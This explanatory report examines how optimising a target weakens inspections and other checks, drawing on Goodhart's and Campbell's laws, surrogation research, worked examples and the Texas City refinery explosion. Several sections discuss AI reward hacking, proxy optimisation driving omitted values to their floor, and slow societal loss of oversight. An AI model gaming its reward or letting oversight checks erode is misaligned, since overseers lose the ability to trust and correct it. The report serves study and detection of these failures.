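# How optimising a measure can weaken oversight without anyone intending it, and how to identify it

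## What it means for a measure to weaken a check

Organisations judge much of their work by numbers, such as cases closed, patients seen, tests passed and complaints resolved. They also use inspections, reviews, audits and monitors to catch mistakes. Sometimes the effort to improve a number makes one of these safeguards worse at finding faults, although nobody intended to weaken it. Economists, psychologists and accounting researchers have studied parts of this problem since at least the 1970s. AI developers now face it too, because they train models to raise a score and then depend on other tests and monitors to detect when the models go wrong.

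Suppose a town employs a food inspector to visit restaurant kitchens, and her manager judges her by visits per week. Visits per week is a measure, a number that people use to judge how well something is going. It becomes a target once the manager rewards her for raising it. It is also a proxy, because the town wants safe food but cannot observe that directly, so it counts visits instead. Each visit is a check, meaning any step whose purpose is to catch faults. Oversight includes all the checks on the town's kitchens, such as laboratory tests of food samples and the telephone line for complaints, as well as the council's power to close a kitchen that fails.

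The strength of a check is its catch rate, the share of real faults that it finds. The number of faults the inspector reports in a week then depends on three quantities:

faults found = kitchens visited × faults per kitchen × catch rate

Suppose the inspector visits 20 kitchens a week for 90 minutes each, the average kitchen has two serious faults, and she finds 80% of them. She reports 32 faults and misses 8. Her manager then sets a target of 30 visits. Her hours stay the same, so each visit shrinks to an hour, and she stops looking behind the refrigerators. If her catch rate falls to 50%, she reports 30 faults a week and misses 30. Visits have risen by half, and reported faults have barely changed. Reported faults per visit have dropped from 1.6 to 1.0, which the manager may well take as a sign that kitchens are getting cleaner. The town's records can't rule that out, because they cover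 only visits and reported faults, not the faults that existed.

A lower catch rate means the check has weakened, but the change may still be worthwhile. Under the old routine, the inspector didn't visit the ten extra kitchens that week, so all 20 of their faults went unfound. In this example, the hurried inspector finds more faults in total than the careful one did if her catch rate is above about 53%. But diners trust a kitchen that has passed an inspection, so a fault she misses there may do more harm than the same fault in a kitchen that hasn't been inspected.

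### Goodhart's statement and Campbell's

The best-known account of what happens to a measure under pressure comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation and looked for an intermediate quantity they could steer. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each country tended to pick the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of totalling the money in an economy) whose past relationship with national income looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the aggregates that central banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, he offered "Goodhart's Law", which states that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its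 popular wording in 1997, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Later writers have split the idea into several formal variants.

The British episode shows how this can happen without anyone setting out to distort the statistics. The Bank's preferred aggregate was a broad one that included interest-bearing deposits. A 1971 reform encouraged banks to compete for such deposits, and they came to pay so much interest that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had just borrowed. The banks were after market share and the borrowers were after a profit, but the effect was that the aggregate grew far faster than incomes could explain. A narrower aggregate, which the Bank had not preferred, showed no such unexplained growth over the same period. The experience of running the new system was "troublesome and at times unhappy", according to the Sydney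 paper, later reprinted in Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984).

This is weak evidence for a law. An oil shock and a property boom happened in the same years, and critics blamed loose monetary policy for the surge. Goodhart himself describes the remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, wrote more broadly in 1976 that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more "corruption pressures" it faces and the more apt it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His example was the school achievement test. He thought a test may be a good indicator of what pupils have learned when teachers aim at general competence, but that once scores become the goal of teaching, they lose their value as an indicator and also distort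 the teaching.

In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors gave extra lessons to children who had fallen behind, with pay based on each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. They replied, correctly, that the agreed goal was a better score on that test.

The first half of Campbell's statement is close to Goodhart's, but the second half describes a different loss. Goodhart's is about lost information, because the number no longer tracks what it used to. The second half of Campbell's is about damage to the activity being measured. A school that spends one afternoon drilling pupils on the layout of the exam paper may inflate its scores and leave their education otherwise intact. If it drops history to make room for test practice, the children learn less history, and correcting the scores afterwards will not change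 that. Campbell called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal" and limited his claim to the United States, though he suspected from the Soviet literature on factory quotas that the problem was universal.

### When the distorted process is itself a check

In the inspector's case, the target weakens the search for faults, which makes the damage harder to see. If a baker rushes the loaves to meet a target, a later inspection can still find the faults. But if a target makes the inspection itself worse, the number of reported faults tends to fall, as it would if the work had improved. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator uncovered the coaching, and the test scores could not have revealed it because they already included its effects.

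Campbell collected older cases similar to the inspector's. The sociologist Peter Blau had studied an employment office that rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, and found that their interviews were quick and ineffective. Jerome Skolnick, who studied the police, described departments under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and Skolnick believed many of these confessions were false. Each false confession raises the clearance rate, but it also closes a file and presumably ends the search for the real burglar.

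The people in charge of a check may have reasons not to notice. In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart observes that authorities often want to show that they have met a target they set, so they may hold back when they see somebody manipulating the outcome. In the town, the manager who set the target of 30 visits has probably promised that figure to the council. An inspector's warning that the visits are too short would be unwelcome, because the manager's standing depends on meeting the target.

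### Three kinds of conduct that leave the same damage

Three kinds of conduct can produce a low catch rate, and the rate alone is not enough to tell them apart. They differ in what the actor knows and is trying to do.

| Conduct | What the actor knows | What the actor aims at | The inspector's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended decline | Does not realise that the check now finds fewer faults | A better number, from work the actor believes is sound | Cuts each visit to an hour and thinks an hour is enough |
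| Gaming | Realises that the number is rising with no gain in what it stands for | A better number | Logs a two-minute call at the front counter as a full visit |
| Sabotage | Realises that the check or the process will fail | That failure | Passes a kitchen so that its faults stay hidden |

All three can leave the same form in the file: a date, a signature, and an empty box where the faults should be.

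Unintended decline usually begins with local optimisation: improving one's own target without considering the effect on the rest of the process. The inspector plans a tighter route, shortens her conversation with the chef, then shortens the part of the visit that seldom reveals a fault, and each step is sensible on its own. Because she still wants to find faults, the town can fix much of the problem by showing her what she now misses and by changing her target or the time she has.

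The same feedback won't help with an inspector who games the number, because she already knows that the visit at the counter found nothing. The town instead needs an independent record, such as arrival and departure times that the restaurant confirms, or a weaker reward for the number. Neither remedy is enough against sabotage. In that case the town has to remove the person from the work, secure the records, and reinspect every kitchen that person passed, because the missing faults may be the ones somebody wanted missed.

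Either kind of wrong diagnosis does harm. If the town accuses a sincere inspector of sabotage, her colleagues will learn to keep quiet about problems they missed, and the town will lose the information it most needs. Treating a saboteur as overworked gives them more time on each visit and leaves their access unchanged.

The boundaries between the three are blurred. An inspector who suspects that her visits have become too thin, and prefers not to find out, falls somewhere between decline and gaming. Methods for testing intent come later in this report. There is experimental evidence that the mildest of the three is a real possibility and more than a polite excuse.

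### Surrogation

Accounting researchers use the word surrogation for the habit of treating a measure as if it were the thing it measures. For example, a manager whose job is to satisfy customers starts to act as though the survey score were customer satisfaction. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) coined the term in *Lost in Translation*. They predicted that the habit would be stronger when a manager's pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal than when it depended on several measures of the same goal, and two experiments supported the prediction.

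Greed alone would explain much of that, but it wouldn't explain why participants went on favouring the measure after the experimenters removed the incentive, and even when favouring it cost them money.

Choi and colleagues adopt an explanation from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, who argued that people often answer a hard question by answering an easier one without noticing the swap. This requires a goal that is difficult to grasp, a substitute that comes readily to mind, and a person who does not consciously reject the substitution. For example, a food inspector trying to judge whether the food in a town is safe may instead answer the easier question of whether they made their 30 visits that week.

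Later studies examined when surrogation occurs. *Surrogation*, a study of measurement and mental effort, finds that the presence of a measure is enough to cause it, even when no pay depends on the measure. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, by the three researchers who ran the original experiments, finds that people who had helped choose a strategy were less prone to confuse it with its measures. Discussing the strategy without a say in the choice did not have the same effect. In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) gave a short business case to 80 people recruited online to stand in for managers. Those on performance pay surrogated significantly more than those on fixed pay, but whether the organisational culture was controlling or flexible made no difference.

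Akinyele also gives an example close to that of the inspector, though without testing it. Auditors who must follow a set audit programme can come to treat completing it as doing a good audit, although the programme is only the minimum. The main limit of this research for anyone investigating a real check is that the participants made business decisions in short exercises, and the experiments did not measure whether an inspection found fewer faults. The experiments make it credible that a sincere person could let a check weaken, but they do not show how often that is the right explanation.

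Real cases tend to mix surrogation with deliberate gaming. Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent while the bank tracked its cross-selling, the sale of further products to existing customers, every day. In an analysis carried by the NZ Herald, Michael Harris and Bill Tayler argue that the bank's actual strategy was to build long-term relationships, and that people came to treat the cross-selling figure as the strategy. Surrogation cannot fully explain the case, though. Someone who opens an account in a customer's name without asking can hardly believe that this deepens the relationship, and Harris and Tayler also list sales quotas, financial incentives and a permissive culture among the possible causes. A clerk could be gaming the figure while a manager sincerely took its rise as a sign of customer loyalty.

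One person can also move between the categories. Jeremiah Bentley, another accounting researcher, found that people who distort their decisions to suit a rewarded measure tend to believe in the measure more strongly afterwards, possibly because the belief makes their conduct easier to live with. An inspector who knowingly cut corners at first may, two years later, sincerely believe that an hour is enough.

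### The order of an investigation

Anyone who suspects that a target has weakened a check has four questions to answer, and the order matters.

1. Has the check weakened? This calls for a catch rate, or a fair estimate of one, before and after the target came in. The count of reported faults cannot settle it, because cleaner kitchens and worse inspections both lower the count. If the catch rate has held steady, there is no decline to explain, however much people dislike the target.

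2. Did the target cause it? The inspector's catch rate may have dropped because the town cut her training, or because restaurants installed equipment she does not know. Relaxing a target that was not the cause leaves the check as weak as it was.

3. Did anyone intend it? An early accusation makes people guard their records, and the answers to the first two questions depend on those records. There is an exception: where the signs already point to sabotage and harm may be continuing, the investigator should secure the evidence and restrict access at once, and work out the rest afterwards.

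4. Has the repair worked? This needs the same measurement as the first question, taken again. If the inspector goes back to 20 visits a week, the town knows that she has followed the new instruction. It does not yet know whether she has started looking behind the refrigerators again.

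## How pursuing a measure wears down a check nobody is attacking

The food inspector's catch rate fell because her target counted visits but not the time she spent searching. People can shift effort away from any check in this way, and simple arithmetic shows how fast the damage grows.

### A worked example

Suppose a bank employs a reviewer to read loan files before it pays out the money. He has 480 minutes a day, and 2% of the files contain a serious fault, such as a forged payslip. If a file has a fault, t minutes of reading will catch it with probability

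1 − e^(−t/20)

This curve results when each extra minute of reading has the same chance, about 5%, of exposing a fault he has not yet seen. The first minute adds almost five percentage points to his catch rate, and the fortieth adds 0.7. When the bank starts to judge him by files closed per day, he cuts his reading time from 40 minutes a file to 20, then to 10.

| Minutes per file | Files closed per day | Catch rate | Faults found per day | Faults missed per day |
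|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 86% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 24 | 63% | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 48 | 39% | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Files closed have quadrupled, but missed faults have risen about eighteenfold, from one every six weeks to almost three a week. This is because he now receives four times as many faulty files and also overlooks 61% of the faults in them, up from 14%.

He also finds more faults than before, so a dashboard that shows files closed and faults found improves on both measures. The missed faults will be discovered only when borrowers default, perhaps years later. Paying him for faults found as well would push him in the same direction, because he finds faults fastest in the first minutes of reading. At one minute a file he would find 0.47 faults a day and miss 9.

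Whether the faster pace is a mistake depends partly on what happens to the files he leaves unread, as it did with the kitchens the inspector never reached. If the files wait in a queue, the extra faults he misses by hurrying are new harm. But suppose 48 files arrive each day and the bank pays out on whatever he hasn't read by evening. At 40 minutes a file, he leaves 36 unread, and about 0.75 faults a day get past the bank in total. At 10 minutes a file, he reads all 48 and the total falls to 0.58, so the faster pace protects the bank better.

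Speed has some value even when files wait. If a missed fault costs the bank less than about 59 closed files are worth, 10 minutes per file is the best of the three paces. If it costs more than about 83 closed files are worth, 40 minutes is best, and between those two values 20 minutes is best. The bank needs to know the catch rate to make that choice. These figures are invented, and a later section covers the evidence on real reviewers.

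### Why effort leaves the unmeasured task

Economists have a standard model of this shift. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered an employer who needs several things from a worker and can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a builder renovating a house. The owner can easily tell whether the builder finished on time, but can hardly measure courtesy or attention to detail. The owner pays

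wage = β + α × measured performance

where β is a fixed sum and α is the reward for each unit of performance. The model assumes that the builder has a single stock of attention, and that an hour costs him the same whichever task he spends it on. He also does a certain amount of work without any bonus, since he doesn't dislike all work. Finally, the unmeasured task is vital: if he gives it no attention, the job is worth nothing to the owner.

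Under these assumptions the best value of α is zero. On a fixed wage, the builder doesn't mind how he divides his hours and will follow the owner's wishes. With any bonus, however small, he will spend all his time on the measured task, because it takes the same effort as the unmeasured one and only it earns him extra.

That all-or-nothing result comes from treating the two tasks as perfect substitutes. Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out the more general case. If the measure contains no noise and the worker does some of each task, the best reward is

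α = B_m − B_u × (C_mu / C_uu)

Here B_m and B_u are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C_mu is how much harder further effort on one task becomes as the worker does more of the other, and C_uu is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes harder as the worker does more of it. When the tasks compete for attention, C_mu is positive and the employer should offer a smaller reward for the measured task. When work on one makes the other easier, C_mu is negative, and rewarding the measured task helps the unmeasured one too. For example, a loan reviewer who handles many similar files may learn where forgeries usually sit, so a target for files closed could for a while raise both his speed and the share of forgeries he catches. An investigator therefore needs to know whether the target and the check compete for the same time.

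*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the model to AI systems. Training teaches an AI system to increase a score, called the reward, that covers only some of the qualities developers want. A covered quality receives effort in proportion to λr + (1 − λ)w, where w is the quality's true importance, r is its weight in the score, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the score drives behaviour. An uncovered quality receives effort in proportion to only (1 − λ)w, so it always gets less effort relative to its importance than a covered one. Wang and Huang accept that this shortfall shrinks when work on a covered quality also improves an uncovered one, as careful reasoning may improve both accuracy and clarity.

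Wang and Huang also argue that the gap widens as developers give an AI system more tools, because tools can fail in combination. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so a testing budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools covers a shrinking share of the possible failures. A grader could score the finished job as a whole, but they reply that a single score covers only one dimension of quality. That is hard to reconcile with their own model, where the agent already responds to one weighted total and the harm depends on which qualities the total leaves out.

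They also assume, without proving it, that a fixed evaluation covers less as systems become more capable, because longer and more complex work is harder to assess. If so, a check can weaken even if the people running it spend as much time on each case as before and the system under review has no strategy to weaken it.

### What happens to whatever the proxy leaves out

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer can choose a different wage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked what happens when a machine optimises an incomplete proxy indefinitely. They describe the world as a list of attributes that a person cares about, only some of which the proxy counts. More of any attribute is better, but increasing it uses up a shared resource, and each attribute has a minimum value.

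Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so it would not have settled. They add that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal", since a floor can be quite tolerable.

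Unlimited losses require stronger conditions. Any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must be either impossible or undesirable, which is roughly what happens when every attribute has diminishing returns. The lowest possible value of at least one attribute the proxy omits must also be low enough for the loss to outweigh the gains elsewhere. The proxy must stay the same throughout.

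Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four values can add up to at most 100. The total is highest, at 20, when each value is 5. If the system counts only revenue and engagement and drives the other two to zero, revenue and engagement each reach about 7.1, and the total is about 14. When they plotted such a case, total value first rose, then levelled off and fell.

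They prove that a proxy produces these early, real gains if it counts the attributes that matter most at the starting point, and if the machine gives up an omitted attribute only to gain a counted one. An unchanged target can therefore do good in its first year and harm in its third.

The NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) include a summary that reduces the main theorem to the claim that an optimal agent can do arbitrarily badly if the space of outcomes contains an arbitrarily bad region. The meta-review also raised doubts about how well the results apply to current real-world settings. Those doubts are fair for a workplace check, because the agent in the theorem gives no weight to what the proxy omits, while most workplace reviewers want to find faults.

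The theorem is still useful to an investigator because it directs attention to the floor. Suppose the bank's software will not release a loan until the reviewer has phoned the employer named on the payslip. He may spend far less time reading, but he still has to make that call. If he reads only out of habit, the floor can drop a little every month.

### The variants of Goodhart's law

A measure can also mislead people about a check even when effort hasn't shifted. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimising a proxy can break its connection with the goal.

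The regressional variant comes from noise. Anyone who selects the highest score selects partly for quality and partly for luck. Suppose a software team tests fifty automated monitors on the same twenty known bugs, and each monitor has a 60% chance of catching each bug. If their successes are independent, the best of the fifty will usually catch 16 or more, which looks like a catch rate of at least 80%. The team may then drop a manual review because of a figure inflated by luck, when the monitor still catches only 60% of bugs on average.

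In the extremal variant, a relationship that held in the ordinary range fails outside it. The bank's old records may show that reviewers who closed 14 files a day caught a larger share of faults than those who closed 10, because the faster reviewers were more experienced. If the bank concludes that speed and quality go together and schedules 48 files a day for everyone, it is relying on that relationship at a pace its records don't cover.

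Causal failures occur when somebody acts on the measure, or on something connected with it, and in doing so changes the relationship between the measure and what it is meant to track. In a chemical plant, infrequent alarms usually indicate a stable process. If a manager raises the temperature at which the alarm sounds, to spare the operators false alarms, it sounds less often, but the process is no steadier and the alarm now misses some real overheating. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher whose pupils sit two tests with related scores. If the teacher teaches general exam technique, the relation between the two scores is likely to weaken, and a school that used one test to confirm the other then loses part of its check.

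The variants call for different precautions. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, a post that accompanied the paper, Manheim (2018) argued that people can deal with regressional and extremal failures by stopping short of the extreme and verifying the result independently before going further. Such caution does less against a causal mistake, because people will judge the risk of a step using the same wrong picture of what causes what.

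So far, only the person relying on the measure has acted. The adversarial variant adds a second actor with different goals, who responds to the measure and can cause any of the other failures. Correcting the measure may then only prompt a new response. Manheim and Garrabrant include Campbell's law in this variant, along with the "cobra effect", named after a possibly legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them.

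The definition of "adversarial" requires only that the two actors' goals differ. The bank's reviewer meets it once his pay depends on how many files he closes, even if he sincerely believes that ten minutes is enough. The term can cover unintended decline, gaming and sabotage, so calling a case adversarial does not show what anyone intended.

### Whether strong optimisation must end badly

Researchers disagree about how much damage results when people or machines optimise a proxy harder. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the answer depends on the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, particularly on how often it is extreme. Human height has a light tail, meaning that extreme values are so rare that nobody is ten times as tall as the average. Wealth has a heavy tail, and some people are thousands of times richer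 than the average. If the discrepancy has a heavy tail, the highest scores can come mostly from enormous discrepancies, and selecting for those scores may do nothing for the goal (a weak Goodhart effect) or harm it (a strong one).

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allowed the goal and the discrepancy to depend on each other, and added a benign outcome. In the benign case, the measure gradually stops distinguishing between high scorers, but the goal keeps rising. This happens when the goal and the discrepancy follow bell curves and the goal varies more. Among cases that score above a high threshold m, the average value of the goal is then approximately

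m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the discrepancy, and c their covariance. If a is 4, b is 1 and the two are unrelated, each extra point on the threshold brings 0.8 points of the goal, however high the threshold goes. The correlation fades because the selected cases have almost identical scores, and the scores can no longer explain the differences that remain between them.

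Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example in which pushing the measure up drives the goal towards its minimum. In this example, the goal has a light tail, the discrepancy has a heavy one, and large discrepancies tend to accompany poor results. They prove these outcomes for particular distributions, but do not establish which of those distributions real measures follow.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, accept that benign cases exist but consider them unlikely for general-purpose AI. A training objective leaves many dimensions of human preferences unconstrained, and the discrepancy can grow along any of them. They conclude that a strong effect is a plausible default. Because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, they want a limit on how far developers optimise such systems.

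Their case for caution is better than their case for that default. They hold that nobody can know the tail of the discrepancy, which is a good reason to leave a safety margin but is not evidence that the tail is heavy. They also take the mathematics to show that a heavier tail in the discrepancy means a worse result. In the strong example of Majka and El-Mhamdi, however, the goal collapses faster when the tail is lighter. The result also depends on how the discrepancy and the goal vary together.

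Later work partly supports both sides. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes leads to catastrophe. Under the same conditions, an agent that acts at random is safe, and one with suitably limited capability produces valuable results. They also note that most recorded cases of reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits a loophole in its objective, have been benign. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes the moderate view that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance on the real goal, and that a proxy needs to be validated under the optimisation pressure it will face.

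An organisation can often do that for a check, because it can measure the catch rate each time it raises the target. It also has to decide whether to judge the check by its catch rate or by the number of faults it finds per day, because a change can ruin the first while improving the second. As the loan reviewer's reading time shrinks towards zero, his catch rate falls towards zero, but the faults he finds per day rise towards their maximum of 0.48.

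### The same mechanism across a society

Some researchers think that this mechanism could weaken oversight across whole societies. In the first part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) suggested that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure", and that this could lead to a slow catastrophe rather than the stereotypical one in which a malicious AI suddenly seizes power. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a sceptical response, sets out the reasoning. People already find it easier to pursue goals they can measure, and the difference is much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. As AI improves, society would therefore pursue measurable goals well past the point where they match what people want. For example, complaints to a regulator could fall because firms behave better, or because automated replies wear the complainants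 out.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a different safeguard, which is that institutions need people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need employees and customers, so both have reasons to keep people reasonably content. As organisations replace people with AI to perform better, they need people less, and people lose influence even if nobody intends it.

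The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, objected that Christiano's fear does not fit what economists know about agents, the people one pays to act on one's behalf. Agents can earn extra pay, called agency rents, when their employer cannot see everything they know and do, but abler agents don't necessarily leave the employer worse off. Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* quotes a passage in which Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to manage a kingdom. Hanson finds it far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable managers.

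In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the objection and concluded that the economic findings are hard to apply to AI, whether as reassurance or as warning. Economists have rarely modelled agents more intelligent than their employers, the models are brittle, and agency rents capture only part of what could go wrong. This weakens Hanson's reassurance and, equally, the support Christiano can draw from a result like Holmstrom and Milgrom's.

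A more serious difficulty for the society-wide argument is that people can correct a bad measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's employer, who understands the problem, drops the bonus. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimisation can keep producing gains if people revise the proxy often enough and the machine changes the world slowly enough. Societies do revise their measures after scandals, elections and audits, and they can use AI to help find what the old measures missed. Competition may slow this down, since a firm that abandons a flattering measure on its own can lose business to rivals that keep it. The damage becomes lasting only if auditors, courts and journalists lose the ability to expose bad measures, or the people they inform lose the power to act. Whether AI is having either effect is an empirical question that the theorems cannot settle.

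## Finding the checks most at risk

A bank, a hospital or a refinery runs far more checks than anyone can test at once, so an investigator has to choose where to start. A map of the process helps with that choice. It is a table with one row for each check, and each row answers five questions:

1. Which faults should the check catch?
2. What evidence does it rely on?
3. Who bears its cost, in money, time or delay?
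4. Which target competes with it?
5. Who would notice if it stopped working, and how soon?

The loan reviewer should catch forged payslips and similar faults, using a file that the applicant mostly supplied. The more time he spends reading each file, the less he has to meet his target for files closed. If he starts to miss forgeries, the first people who could notice are the bank's collections staff, long afterwards, and they may well blame the economy for the unpaid loans.

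The investigator should fill in each row by watching the work and asking the people who do it, because the manual describes only what ought to happen. Where practice and the manual differ, the map should include both.

### Answers that signal danger

A check is at risk when the team that runs it or pays for it is also the team it slows down in meeting a target. Suppose a software team is judged on how often it releases new versions, and can shorten its own test run. It has a reason to do so whenever it is busy, and it doesn't need approval from anyone outside the team.

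A check is more at risk when the harm from skipping it is delayed. A team will probably restore a skipped test if skipping it causes a crash the same afternoon. But if the harm takes five years to appear, whoever skipped the test may have changed jobs, and nobody connects the harm to the missing test.

Some checks also fail silently, as a broken alarm does, and something similar can happen with whole administrations. Niu (2026) found in *The Chancellor Trap* that AI failures reach the public record less often in countries with more capable and more digitised governments, after allowing for the growth of AI there. Niu argues that smoothly run administrations absorb failures before outsiders see them. But capable governments may also have fewer failures, which would produce the same figures.

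The entry for evidence is worth rechecking if the check examines a record of the work rather than the work itself. An auditor can't tell from a maintenance log whether somebody made the repairs listed in it. If a supervisor relies on the same log, one false log entry can mislead both of them, so the second check adds little.

If nobody can say which faults a check is supposed to catch, nobody can measure its catch rate, and the organisation might do better to drop it.

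Almost every check takes somebody's time, so a competing target is weak evidence on its own that a check is at risk. I would worry most about a check that has a competing target and whose failure nobody would notice soon, because people have a reason to let it weaken and may not learn that it needs fixing until much later. I would also give priority to checks where a missed fault would do more harm. These factors can help the investigator decide which checks' catch rates to measure first, but they don't replace the measurement.

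### Why practice drifts

The industrial safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) why such checks tend to keep weakening. He pictured everyday work as moving within three boundaries. Past one the organisation goes broke, past another the workload becomes unbearable, and past the third the work is no longer safe. Managers push work away from financial failure by cutting costs, and workers move it away from overload by finding easier ways to do the job. Both pressures tend to move work towards the safety boundary.

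People also notice some boundaries sooner than others. An overspent budget shows up at the end of the month and exhaustion by the end of the shift, but there may be no sign of the safety boundary until an accident. Several layers of protection can make it even harder to notice, because skipping one has no visible effect as long as the others hold. For example, a technician may think it reasonable to postpone an alarm test because the operators watch the gauge, while the operators think it reasonable to watch the gauge less closely because there is an alarm.

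This picture is qualitative, so we can't use it to work out how fast practice moves or where the boundary lies, and we can fit it to almost any accident afterwards. But it suggests that departures from the written procedure should tend to save money or effort rather than scatter evenly around the procedure, and we can test this against records. This adds a direction over time to the earlier model of how people divide their effort.

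In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why warnings don't stop the drift. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. Engineers had found damage to the seals in these joints after earlier flights. Each time, the shuttle had come home safely, and they came to treat a little more damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She concluded that the people involved had largely followed their organisation's rules and had not knowingly gambled with lives, so the decline was unintended.

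### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit that makes petrol components, and an explosion and fire followed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reconstructs the events in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

The operators pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any. The procedure called for a depth of about six and a half feet. The level gauge covered only the bottom nine feet of the tower, and its calibration was wrong for the liquid inside. Shortly before the explosion, the gauge showed 7.9 feet and falling, when the liquid stood at 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The tower overflowed, relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud. An idling pickup truck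 probably ignited it. The explosion injured 180 people and killed 15, all of them in or near office trailers close to the unit.

Operators had filled the tower past the top of the gauge many times before. The Board's investigators examined computer records of 19 start-ups over five years, including the last one. In 15 of them the liquid rose beyond the gauge's range, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. The level passed the high-alarm setting 65 times and the low-alarm setting only nine times.

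That is the one-sided pattern Rasmussen's model suggests, but the model only partly explains it. The operators did want to finish start-ups on time. But they also knew that too little liquid could wreck a furnace and didn't know that too much was dangerous, so they avoided the hazard they understood. The 19 start-ups also don't show that practice was changing over time. There is clearer evidence of change in spending. Maintenance spending fell by 41% during the 1990s, and after BP took over the refinery in 1999, it set a target of cutting fixed costs by a further 25%.

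Normalisation of deviance describes the operators better than their managers, because the operators had seen high levels many times without a disaster. Engineers and supervisors told the investigators they were unaware of the deviations, although the data was on the computer network. BP had installed a program to report when units ran outside their limits, and refinery managers cited it to head office as an important control. But nobody had activated its reporting feature, and its limits for this unit didn't include a maximum level for the tower.

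An earlier safety review had made matters worse by deciding that an overfilled tower was not a credible scenario, partly because the tower had a level gauge and an alarm. Neither instrument then went on the list of safety-critical equipment, and the refinery maintained both poorly. The investigators found no record of any work on the gauge in the previous five years.

### What the injury rate measured

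BP's managers paid attention to safety, but mostly to personal safety, which covers falls, vehicle accidents and other hazards that usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety covers leaks, fires and explosions. Their main measure was the recordable injury rate, the number of injuries and illnesses, excluding deaths, per 100 full-time workers each year. For 2003 and 2004 it was the only safety measure in the site's bonus scheme, where it counted for 10% of the bonus and cost categories for 50%.

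The refinery looked excellent on this measure. Its rate was a third of the industry average, even though three workers died there in 2004. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

After the explosion, BP commissioned an outside review of its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, James Baker, concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. It added that BP was not the only company to do this.

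The mistake is easy to make. Suppose a plant's chance of a major explosion rises from 1% a year to 5%. Its injury rate might not change at all, because injuries such as sprained ankles don't depend on level gauges. Even its record of past explosions would be weak evidence of the change, because the plant has a 95% chance of going five years without one at the lower risk and a 77% chance at the higher.

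Leaks are more frequent and so more informative. The Baker Panel obtained the refinery's counts of incidents in which material escaped from its equipment, which rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. Better reporting could explain part of the rise, but I doubt it explains most of it, because in 2004 a ruptured pipe also caused a fire that did $30 million of damage, and hot water and steam fatally burned two workers.

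After three serious incidents at BP's refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, three of the company's engineers wrote in 2004 that measures such as days away from work were a poor guide to process safety. One of the engineers managed process safety at Texas City.

Improving injury rates reassured the people who could have stepped in. A BP vice president told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that executives had considered further intervention at Texas City but did not act because injury rates had improved. The injury target does not by itself explain the neglect of the gauge, though, because spending had been falling since 1992, years before BP owned the refinery.

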